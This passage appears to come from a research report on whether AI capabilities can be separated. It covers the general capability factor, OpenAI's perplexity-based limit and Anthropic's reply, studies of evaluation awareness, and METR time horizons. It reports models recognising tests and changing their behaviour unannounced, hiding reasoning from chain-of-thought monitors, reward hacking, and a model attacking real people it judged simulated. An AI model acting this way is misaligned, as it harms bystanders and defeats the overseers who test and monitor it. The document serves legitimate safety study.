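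Existing models that read English well also tend to read French well. However strong that correlation is, a model trained on text with all the French removed would not read French. The same approach would fail for reasoning about cause and effect, because nearly every kind of text involves some, and removing it all would leave almost nothing to learn from. Both abilities might have identical loadings on the general factor, so the loadings alone would not show which one a developer could remove this way.

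The correlation between two abilities also depends on which systems are included. Suppose that scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.73 across a hundred general models. Analysts then add ten specialised systems, each 3 standard deviations above the general models' average on A and 2 below it on B. The correlation across all 110 systems is only about 0.12, although the general models have not changed. The specialised systems show that A can exist without B, but analyses of language models leave such systems out.

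Leaving out narrow systems such as AlphaGo is reasonable when the aim is to compare general assistants, but it makes the correlation a poor guide to which combinations of abilities are possible. AlphaGo shows that skill at Go does not require knowledge of law. It does not prove that the safety plans can work, because they need a system that can do something like original research in biology, which might require much broader abilities than Go does.

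A low correlation between two abilities would not show that they can be separated either. The ADeLe Team, a group that rates test questions by the abilities they require, points out that factor analysis cannot detect an ability that every model in the sample has, or one that they all lack, because the method relies on differences between models. For instance, every current model can write grammatical English, so differences in grammar explain almost none of the differences in legal skill. That does not mean a developer could easily build a model that understands law but not grammar. Similarly, if all advanced models had a dangerous trait to the same degree, the trait would not show up in the general factor, but it might still be impossible to remove.

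### A threshold model

A small model makes it easier to see what a plan requires. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from any study. Let *f* be a system's position on the general factor, and let each ability be its loading times *f* plus a specific part:

A = *λ*_A*f* + *s*_A and B = *λ*_B*f* + *s*_B.

The plan works if A is at least *U*, the level at which the system is useful enough, and B is below *D*, the level at which it becomes dangerous.

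Suppose both loadings are 1 and there are no specific parts, so A and B both equal *f*, and suppose *D* is 7. If a job needs *U* = 5, any system with *f* between 5 and 7 can do it safely. If the job needs *U* = 10, training must lower B by more than 3, and if it needs *U* = 15, by more than 8. A method of suppressing B could therefore work well on today's assistants and fail on a system meant for original research, even if it lowered B by the same amount in both.

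A weaker link between B and the general factor lets A rise further before the developer has to reduce B, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose B must stay below 7 and its loading is 0.6. When A is at 10, B is at 6 and the developer need not do anything. When A is at 15, B is at 9 and the developer must reduce it by more than 2.

So far, training has lowered B at no cost to A. Suppose instead that each unit taken off B also takes *c* units off A. The developer must then raise *f* to restore A, which raises B again. Working this through, the total reduction in B has to exceed

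(*U* − *D*)/(1 − *c*).

| Loss of A for each unit taken off B (*c*) | Reduction in B needed for *U* = 10 | Reduction in B needed for *U* = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 3 | more than 8 |
| 0.5 | more than 6 | more than 16 |
| 0.9 | more than 30 | more than 80 |
| 1 | impossible | impossible |

The claim that training can move only the general factor means that *c* is 1. If *c* is close to 0, even a very strong correlation between A and B is not an obstacle to the plan. Researchers cannot read *c* from benchmark tables. They have to measure it by suppressing one ability and checking how much of the others remains, and the result may differ for each pair of abilities and each training method.

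Real capabilities also lack units like these. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that existing measures can show which of two models is more capable but not by how much. The intervals on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, depend on the S-shaped curve its makers chose to relate ability to scores, and other curves can fit the data about as well. A developer could still establish that a model is above *U* or below *D*, because that requires only an ordering. But a five-point gap may be much harder to open at one part of the scale than at another.

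### Grounds for optimism

Burnham leans slightly toward the hopeful view that developers can shape a model's profile of abilities, at least for abilities that do not come automatically with pretraining. The ADeLe Team likewise thinks it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three underlying abilities while calling their performance "jagged", meaning surprisingly good at some things and bad at others. Its method defines 18 abilities in advance, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. Raters score how much of each ability a question demands, and the researchers use a model's past results to predict which new questions it will answer correctly.

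In a trial on 15 models, the method compared a question that a model had answered correctly with one that it had got wrong, both from tests that were new to the method. It gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success between 73% and 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detailed profile therefore helps predict which questions a model will answer correctly. Developers may still be unable to change one part of the profile at will, because all 18 abilities could differ in level and still rise together. But a good profile would help a developer check whether suppressing one ability had damaged anything else.

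A small lag in B may also be enough for a plan to work. Suppose a harmful project takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the project in 36% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 80% of the time completes it in about 1%. A modest weakness in B could therefore make the project impractical, and such weaknesses are common even among existing models. Under the assumptions used earlier, about 39% of models that are 3 standard deviations above average on A would be at least one standard deviation lower on B than on A. The protection is weaker if the system can check its work and retry failed steps, or if a person can help with the steps it finds hard. It also declines as general capability rises, unless developers keep suppressing B.

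The last ground for optimism assumes that abilities cannot be separated. If every dangerous ability rises with one factor, developers only have to track that factor, learn roughly where the danger begins and stop before that point. In the threshold model, this could work without suppressing B as long as *U* is below *D*, so that systems become useful before they become dangerous. Society would have to give up any benefits beyond the stopping point.

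### Grounds for pessimism

The opposite possibility is that useful work begins above the danger level and that B cannot be reduced without losing A. Pachocki's forecast is consistent with this. He expects that as models get better at predicting text, they will become more aware of when they are being trained or evaluated, and the main current methods of checking their alignment will work less well. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that models have already become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

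Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, partly agrees. Developers often monitor a model by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it out. He also notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its chain of thought contains when asked.

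Not every unwanted trait appears to rise with capability, though. The same article gives Anthropic's automated misalignment scores for four recent models, where a lower score means less bad behaviour. The scores fall as the models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But these are only four models from one company, and all of them had training intended to improve their behaviour. Kaplan adds that larger models are also more aware of being evaluated. The scores could therefore be falling because the models behave better or because they more often recognise the test.

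Even if every technical hope above is met, developers might choose not to separate abilities, because buyers reward systems that do everything. In the contingent world, each ability costs money, which makes separation easier, but developers pay for abilities because somebody wants them. How much this matters depends on the ability. Few legitimate customers will pay for skill at making pathogens, so a company loses little by leaving it out. Many will pay for a system that can plan a project and carry it out with little supervision, which is close to what some safety plans are meant to avoid.

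Buyers do not always want generality. Burnham mentions two specialised products that sold well enough to be prominent in 2025, OpenAI's Codex models for programming and Tab, a model that completes code in the editor Cursor. But both specialise in a profitable field, and a company has no commercial reason to make a programming model weak at anything else. Burnham also expects that in a contingent world progress will stay broad only while growth and investment continue, because every improvement costs money. If money became scarce, developers would presumably drop the least profitable abilities, which might not be the most dangerous ones.

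### OpenAI's proposal for a limit on one scale

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed to use a single scale in roughly the way described above, as something to watch and a place to stop. The scale is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. If *pᵢ* is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *n* tokens

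log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) Σ log *pᵢ*.

Researchers also call this quantity the *pretraining loss* when they measure it on a model that has only been pretrained. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every correct token with certainty would score 0. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means it was about 47%.

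Pachocki's essay gives OpenAI's own measurements. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of a chain of thought. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and that none of them cross a limit until methods for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour have reached a definite milestone.

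Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea eight days later, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In their post, they call perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They want the test for passing the first limit to be whether developers can monitor the model reliably. Later limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

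The proposal does not depend on separating abilities, since a limit on perplexity holds back mathematics and medicine along with everything dangerous. It works if models can do enough useful work within the limit without becoming dangerous. But developers cannot tell from perplexity where the dangers begin. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have said in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity, and he does not know what will appear below 0.70. In the threshold model's terms, developers would be choosing a stopping point without knowing *D*.

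They may also have little time to choose. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-running research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to help from AI systems.

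The scale has technical problems that he acknowledges. Developers train on different mixtures of data and measure perplexity on different texts, so their figures are not comparable. OpenAI's numbers come from its own unpublished program code, which is an odd basis for measuring general ability because a company that trained mostly on code could score well without having a generally stronger model. Models also divide text into tokens in different ways, and longer tokens are harder to predict, which alone can change the average. Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so the score has an unknown floor above 0. Pachocki expects small improvements near that floor to bring large gains in ability, so equal steps on the scale would not mean equal gains in ability.

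Perplexity still has an advantage over the usual alternative, a limit on training computation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers perplexity because much recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently. A limit on computation would miss that progress. Kaplan's own figures support this, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far less.

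### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own loss figures. He shares the proposal's aim, which he describes as preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on pretraining loss.

One is that loss does not register what happens after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the article from IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

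| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Thezvi finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training.

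Pachocki had already listed this as a weakness, and OpenAI proposes to use perplexity together with other evaluations. Kaplan's figures show how large the weakness is and are also evidence against a strict version of the deep explanation. Developers have at least two ways to make models more capable, and only one of them lowers the loss. That does not prove that they can separate, for example, ability in mathematics from ability in law, because a capability index averages over such differences.

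Another drawback is that developers could easily game the measure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the argument that a company could adjust its training to make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model, and so stay within the limit. Loss has tracked ability well for years, but in those years every developer was trying to lower it. Once a limit gives them a reason to keep it high, the relationship may break down. Like the objection to the safety plans, the perplexity proposal relies on a pattern among models built for one purpose, which may not hold among models built for another.

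The third drawback is that if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model can learn from a badly designed environment to get the reward by cheating. A limit meant to slow every ability equally could therefore produce models with less knowledge from pretraining and more training in pursuing rewards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds from Kaplan's post that companies could use the waiting time to look for better training methods and be ready to advance quickly when the limit moved.

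Alongside loss, Kaplan would track capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests placing outside auditors inside companies and delaying internal use of a new model before it helps build its successor. Tracking these measures separately avoids assuming that one number can stand in for every danger. If evading monitors is the concern, developers would test for it directly, and the assessment of a model that was strong overall but poor at evasion would count that weakness in its favor. Evaluation awareness could distort these tests too.

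## Whether situational awareness rises with general capability

Building a capable AI system that lacks situational awareness is much harder if models get better at recognising tests as their general capability rises. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different parts of situational awareness.

### The parts of situational awareness

*Taken out of context* requires a situationally aware model to have three kinds of knowledge. The model must know in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, about as well as an engineer in the field does. It must also be able to recognise which of those stages it is in, and know that all of this applies to itself.

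Safety also depends on what the model does with the knowledge. Suppose a model knows that developers test models with invented office emails, notices that the emails in front of it look invented, and behaves more carefully than it otherwise would. The test result is distorted in this way only if the model knows facts about systems like itself, recognises its current context, and acts on both, so a safety plan can target whichever of the three is easiest to prevent.

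Whether a model acts on the knowledge depends largely on its disposition, but also on its ability to connect something it learned in training to the task at hand.

### Why a capable model might work out what it is

Berglund and colleagues argued in 2023 that situational awareness could appear without anyone training for it. Models learn to predict text that includes research papers, code and social media posts about language models. As models grow, they form more detailed representations of the world, which would come to include earlier models, the companies that built them and the hardware they run on. Eventually a model might also represent itself, which would make its representation of the world more accurate and might help it predict text.

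The argument that situational awareness rises with general capability is most convincing for knowledge of facts about AI. A model that has learned chemistry and law by reading about them will learn the basics of machine learning in the same way. The argument is less convincing for the step from "language models are tested like this" to "I am being tested like this", because a model can do well in pretraining without ever making an accurate statement about itself.

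Training after pretraining rewards a model for accurate statements about itself, such as which company made it. Berglund and colleagues thought that models at the level of GPT-3 had weak situational awareness at best after pretraining alone, while ChatGPT running on GPT-4 seemed to have much more. They suggested that awareness acquired in later training might be easier to control than awareness that emerged from pretraining. But later training uses far less text, and they were unsure how many new concepts a model could learn from it.

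### The 2023 experiments on out-of-context reasoning

A model could do well on a safety test it has never taken by recalling a paper that described the test, even if the prompt did not mention the paper. Berglund and colleagues called this *out-of-context reasoning*, which means using information from training that the prompt neither contains nor clearly refers to. They treated it as a component of situational awareness that they could measure in the models of the time.

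Researchers invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. One called Pangolin answered in German, and one called Aardvark replied to a country's name with that country's telephone code. The researchers trained existing models on descriptions of these chatbots, without any examples of the chatbots' replies. Then they asked each model how Pangolin would answer an ordinary English question. To succeed, the model had to reply in German without writing out any reasoning first.

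When the training material contained 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded at most 6% of the time. It had scored 2% without this training, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, the score rose to 17%. In a harder version, the prompt identified the assistant only as the one made by a fictitious company, Latent. The model had to combine two facts from separate documents, that Latent made Pangolin and that Pangolin spoke German. The best score was 9%.

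Larger models did better in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA families. Even the smallest models could learn to recite the descriptions almost perfectly, so size mainly improved their ability to act on a description. Part of that improvement came from being better at the tasks themselves, since larger models also did better when the prompt stated the task explicitly.

Another experiment tested how a model handles conflicting information, which it would encounter if it learned about itself from the internet. Two invented news sources described each chatbot differently, and examples in the training material showed which source was usually right. When the better source was right 75% of the time, GPT-3 repeated that source's description for 92% of the chatbots without examples.

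The last experiment added reinforcement learning. A LLaMA model received a reward between 0 and 1 for writing a positive film review, plus a bonus of 10 for writing in German, which the prompt did not mention. A model trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon answered in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. A control model, trained on the same material without those descriptions, never earned the bonus, and its reward levelled off at 0.94.

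The scores are low because the models were weak by current standards, and the tasks were artificial. Stronger models may still need paraphrases. This need suggests that models learn to act on facts that appear in many wordings, as basic facts about language models do across the internet. Models might find it harder to exploit a test described in a single obscure document.

### Asking a model and probing it

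Most later work measures evaluation awareness, which is easier to test than situational awareness as a whole. Researchers collect text from tests and from real use, then check whether a model can tell them apart, either by asking it or by looking for the distinction inside the network.

The second method, *probing*, uses the network's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes as it reads. A network processes text in a series of layers, each with its own activations. For each layer, researchers average the activations over a set of test prompts and over a set of ordinary prompts, written here as *h*_test and *h*_use. The difference between the averages gives a direction,

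*v* = (*h*_test − *h*_use)/‖*h*_test − *h*_use‖,

and a new prompt with activations *h* gets the score *v* · *h*, which measures how far it lies in that direction.

Researchers usually summarise the result of either method with the *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt has a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

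A probe with a high AUROC shows that the network contains easily extracted information about the context, but the model may not use it. Asking the model a direct question shows whether it can apply this information, but it may also fail because it does not follow the instruction.

### A power law and its exceptions

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used probes on models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable connections in a network). They took the probe from each model's best layer and measured how far its AUROC was from 0.5. They reported that this distance follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in parameters multiplies it by the same factor. They concluded that developers could forecast evaluation awareness in models not yet built.

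The data are limited for such a strong conclusion. The models came from four families, which are sets of models that a developer builds in the same way at different sizes. Chaudhary and colleagues list five sizes of Gemma, two each of Phi and Llama, and one of GPT-OSS, so only Gemma could show the shape of a trend within a family. They also tested Qwen models and found that the distance did not rise with size, but left them out of the main analysis, reasoning that Qwen's training data probably included some test material.

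The measure is slightly biased towards large models. It uses the layer whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5, and larger networks tend to have more layers, so they have more chances of a high score by luck. The measure also depends on formatting, since the GPT-OSS model produced a much higher AUROC with its standard chat format than with two alternatives. And because the distance from 0.5 can never exceed 0.5, a power law that rises with size must eventually stop holding.

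Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the probing with the same prompts on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen. Manek also asked each model directly whether a text came from testing or deployment, a question that guessing would get right half the time.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
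|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

The probe results for Qwen rise, fall and rise again with size, and both measures fall with size in Gemma. These Gemma models are a generation older than the ones Chaudhary and colleagues tested, so the two sets of Gemma results do not directly contradict each other, but they show that the measures do not always rise with size. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the test questions, by having them complete the questions and by measuring how well they predicted the wording, and found no sign that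 they had.

The two columns of results are almost uncorrelated across the 11 models, with a correlation of about −0.09. The smallest Llama had the clearest internal signal and answered at chance, although it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions.

Model size had a more regular effect on which layer gave the clearest signal. In the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the best layer was at least 96% of the way through the network, while in those with 14 and 32 billion it was within the first 4%. The best layer was also much earlier in the largest Gemma model than in the two smaller ones. Manek suggests that small models may derive the distinction from local details, while large ones represent it early as a property of the whole prompt. But a probe cannot show whether a network first computes the distinction at a given layer or only makes it easier to detect there.

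### Size against instruction tuning

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the main experiment, each model classified 500 conversations as tests or real use. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer performed close to chance. The best, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research.

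Situational awareness rose with model size, but only by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. A developer would have to make a model 5 to 270 times larger to get the same gain from size alone. Letting a model reason at length before answering had no reliable effect.

Part of the gain from instruction tuning could come from answering better rather than from recognising more tests, because a model with only pretraining often does not answer the question. The result is still consistent with the suspicion, raised in 2023, that much of a model's situational awareness comes from training after pretraining.

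A further experiment casts doubt on how well the models recognized tests. Test prompts often look like tests, with multiple-choice options or an impersonal style, so Nayan and colleagues included real requests that looked like benchmark questions and test questions that looked like casual chat. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion from 0.644 to 0.491. These models had apparently learned what benchmarks look like, which is much less useful for gaming a realistic safety test than recognizing a prompt's purpose.

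Gemma's accuracy on a set of questions about whether developers were overseeing it fell from 57.5% to 33.8% when the questions were reworded. But a probe of its internal activations, trained on the original wording, still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the reworded questions. So a developer who trained a model to fail such questions could easily leave the information in the network.

### One ability or several

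If evaluation awareness were a single ability, models that did well on one measure of it should do well on the others. Nayan and colleagues correlated six measures, including classifying conversations, the probe signal, and how much rewording a question changed the answer. Only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. Skill at classifying conversations correlated at −0.11 with the probe signal and −0.18 with the version that separated appearance from purpose. Benchmark scores, by contrast, form a positive manifold, with a typical correlation of 0.73.

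Measurement error could explain some of the missing correlation. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.4 (the share of their variance that reflects real differences between models), a true correlation of 0.73 would appear as about 0.29. That is below the roughly 0.33 needed for significance with around 35 models. Many of these models also scored near chance on at least one measure, and scores near chance are mostly noise. The study is therefore good evidence that no single score can serve as a proxy for evaluation awareness in small open models, but weaker evidence that the underlying abilities are unrelated or would stay unrelated in stronger models.

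The one significant correlation was strong (−0.79) and barely changed after allowing for model size (−0.77). Models that were better at recognising tests changed their response to harmful requests less when the wording around the request changed. Nayan and colleagues also measured how often 35 models complied with harmful requests. On average they complied 18.0% of the time with the plain request, 12.2% when told that the situation was real, and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer. Telling models that the situation was real reduced compliance at least as much as telling them about a grader, so these averages show no sign that models behave well only when they think they are being tested.

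In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 stronger models on more than 14,000 questions about what they call awareness. Larger and more advanced models generally scored higher, and overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100. This is limited evidence that situational awareness rises with general capability, because the situational awareness category also includes causal inference and planning, which are part of general ability on any definition. Only one of the category's four parts, judging whether a text comes from training, testing or deployment, corresponds to recognising the current context.

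Li and colleagues gave a selection of the questions to 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school students. The median model beat all three groups on only one of 13 abilities, judging the stage. It was far behind people on self-awareness, which includes knowing the limits of its own knowledge and which actions are impossible for it. Models can therefore be good at judging what kind of situation they are in even when they judge themselves poorly.

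AwarenessBench also provides an apparent exception to the link with general ability. DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model have nearly equal ratings from people who compare chatbots' answers, but their awareness scores differ a good deal. Li and colleagues report a gap of 24.2, which is presumably a percentage, since the highest and lowest scores of all 18 models are only 20.3 points apart.

### Awareness in the most capable models

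The open models in the scaling studies are much weaker than the leading systems, so their shallow trends are a poor guide to the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has more direct evidence. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

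In 96% of runs of one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

The 96% shows that the thought of being tested is now routine for this model. It does not show how well the model tells tests from real use, because that also depends on how often it has the same thought in real use. For a yes-or-no signal,

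AUROC = ½ + (hit rate − false alarm rate)/2.

If a model flagged 96% of tests as tests, its AUROC would be 0.93 if it also flagged 10% of real tasks, 0.73 if it flagged half of them, and 0.5 if it flagged 96%.

Models sometimes mistake real situations for simulated ones, which can be dangerous. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. So even a very capable model can be wrong about its context, or can describe it correctly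 when asked but not act accordingly.

Anthropic's own measure comes closer to acting on awareness. An investigator with tools for reading the network's internal states reviews each transcript of an automated safety test, and a second model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts at or above that level:

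| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The 43% and the 96% come from different tests, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share of cases in which Mythos 5.2 noticed a test and ignored it. As cheema points out, the figures also do not show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse than it otherwise would, or by how much.

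All these numbers may be too low. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how researchers looking inside Anthropic's Mythos found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning. Models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI found that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

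Evidence from frontier models suggests that situational awareness rises with general capability, but it cannot show why. The most capable models have also had the most post-training, much of it in artificial environments that resemble tests, so either their capability or this training could explain their awareness. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to give equally capable models different amounts of such training and compare their awareness.

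### What a plan for an unaware system could remove

Factual knowledge about AI seems closely tied to general ability in a model trained on a wide range of text. A developer could still try leaving text about AI out of the training data, and the control model that never learned about Pangolin shows on a small scale that a model cannot exploit a fact missing from its training data. How much less useful this would make the model depends on its job. A model for biology research can probably do without papers on how to evaluate language models, but a model for AI safety research needs them.

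The ability to recognise context is harder to remove, because it draws on general reasoning. A researcher who notices that a colleague's data look too neat uses much the same skill as a model that detects that an email looks invented. A model with no knowledge of AI testing might still detect that something was staged, but it would be less able to infer why.

Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested also depends on how closely the test resembles deployment. If the two look exactly the same, no model can tell them apart, however capable it is. Developers can therefore reduce evaluation awareness by making tests more realistic, without removing any of the model's abilities. Anthropic is working on this, but a more capable model needs fewer clues to recognize a test, so the tests have to keep improving.

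Another approach is to suppress the internal signal while the model runs. Nayan and colleagues adjusted the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at three layers, along the direction that separates tests from real use. The model's AUROC for recognising tests fell by up to 0.123, while random adjustments of the same size had no such effect. The adjustment also raised or lowered the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. The signal is thus connected to other behaviour, and a developer who suppressed it would have to measure the side effects.

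Later training seems most able to change whether a model acts on its awareness, because that is largely a disposition. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may notice and mention that it may be in a test, but should behave the same way regardless. A developer who achieved this would not need an unaware model. Current models are far from this. OpenAI, for example, found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching.

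It is hard to check that the training has worked. Researchers need to compare the model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it does not, and the second kind of case is rare with Mythos 5.2. They could suppress the internal signal and repeat the test, but this would give a valid comparison only if the suppression removed most of the model's awareness, including any that the probe had missed. In the meantime, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

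## Whether strong problem-solving requires agency

A system without goals would have to solve hard problems without trying to bring anything about. Whether anyone can build such a system depends on which parts of agency come with general capability.

### The parts of agency

An agent needs a goal, an understanding of its circumstances, a way of working out what to do, and the means to do it. Someone moving house, for example, wants to be in the new home by Friday, knows how much furniture there is, works out that one van won't be enough, and has the money to hire two. One person can supply all four, but people often split them up. A removal firm can provide the plan and the vans while the customer provides only the goal.

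Planning and understanding the situation are abilities, so tests of them can load on the general factor. Understanding the situation covers everything relevant to the goal, not only what a model knows about itself. The means of acting lie mostly outside the model, since developers and customers decide whether it can send email, run programs or spend money, but skill at using those means is also an ability.

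Having a goal is a disposition, which benchmarks do not measure. How long a goal lasts also matters. An *assigned goal* comes from the user's instructions and ends with the task, while a *lasting goal* stays with the system across tasks, whether or not anyone asked for it. Most current AI agents work from assigned goals. An ordinary program gives a language model a written aim, carries out the actions the model proposes, and reports the results back to it.

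A strong problem-solver without agency would need to understand and plan well, but have limited means of acting and no lasting goals. Building such a system looks easier than building an AI that has one ability but lacks another, unless training an AI to plan well also gives it goals.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of long-horizon ability is METR's *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation has skilled professionals attempt most of its tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a curve that can be written as

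P(success) = σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how fast success declines as tasks get longer. In METR's original set of tasks, *β* averaged about 0.6. A model with a horizon of four hours would then succeed at about 65% of two-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, would be only about 48 minutes.

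The horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts would understand.

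Long tasks may be hard mainly because they offer more chances to fail. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of finishing a task of

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

steps. That is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. A model could thus gain a tenfold longer horizon just by making fewer mistakes, with no change in what it tends to pursue.

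Horizons doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

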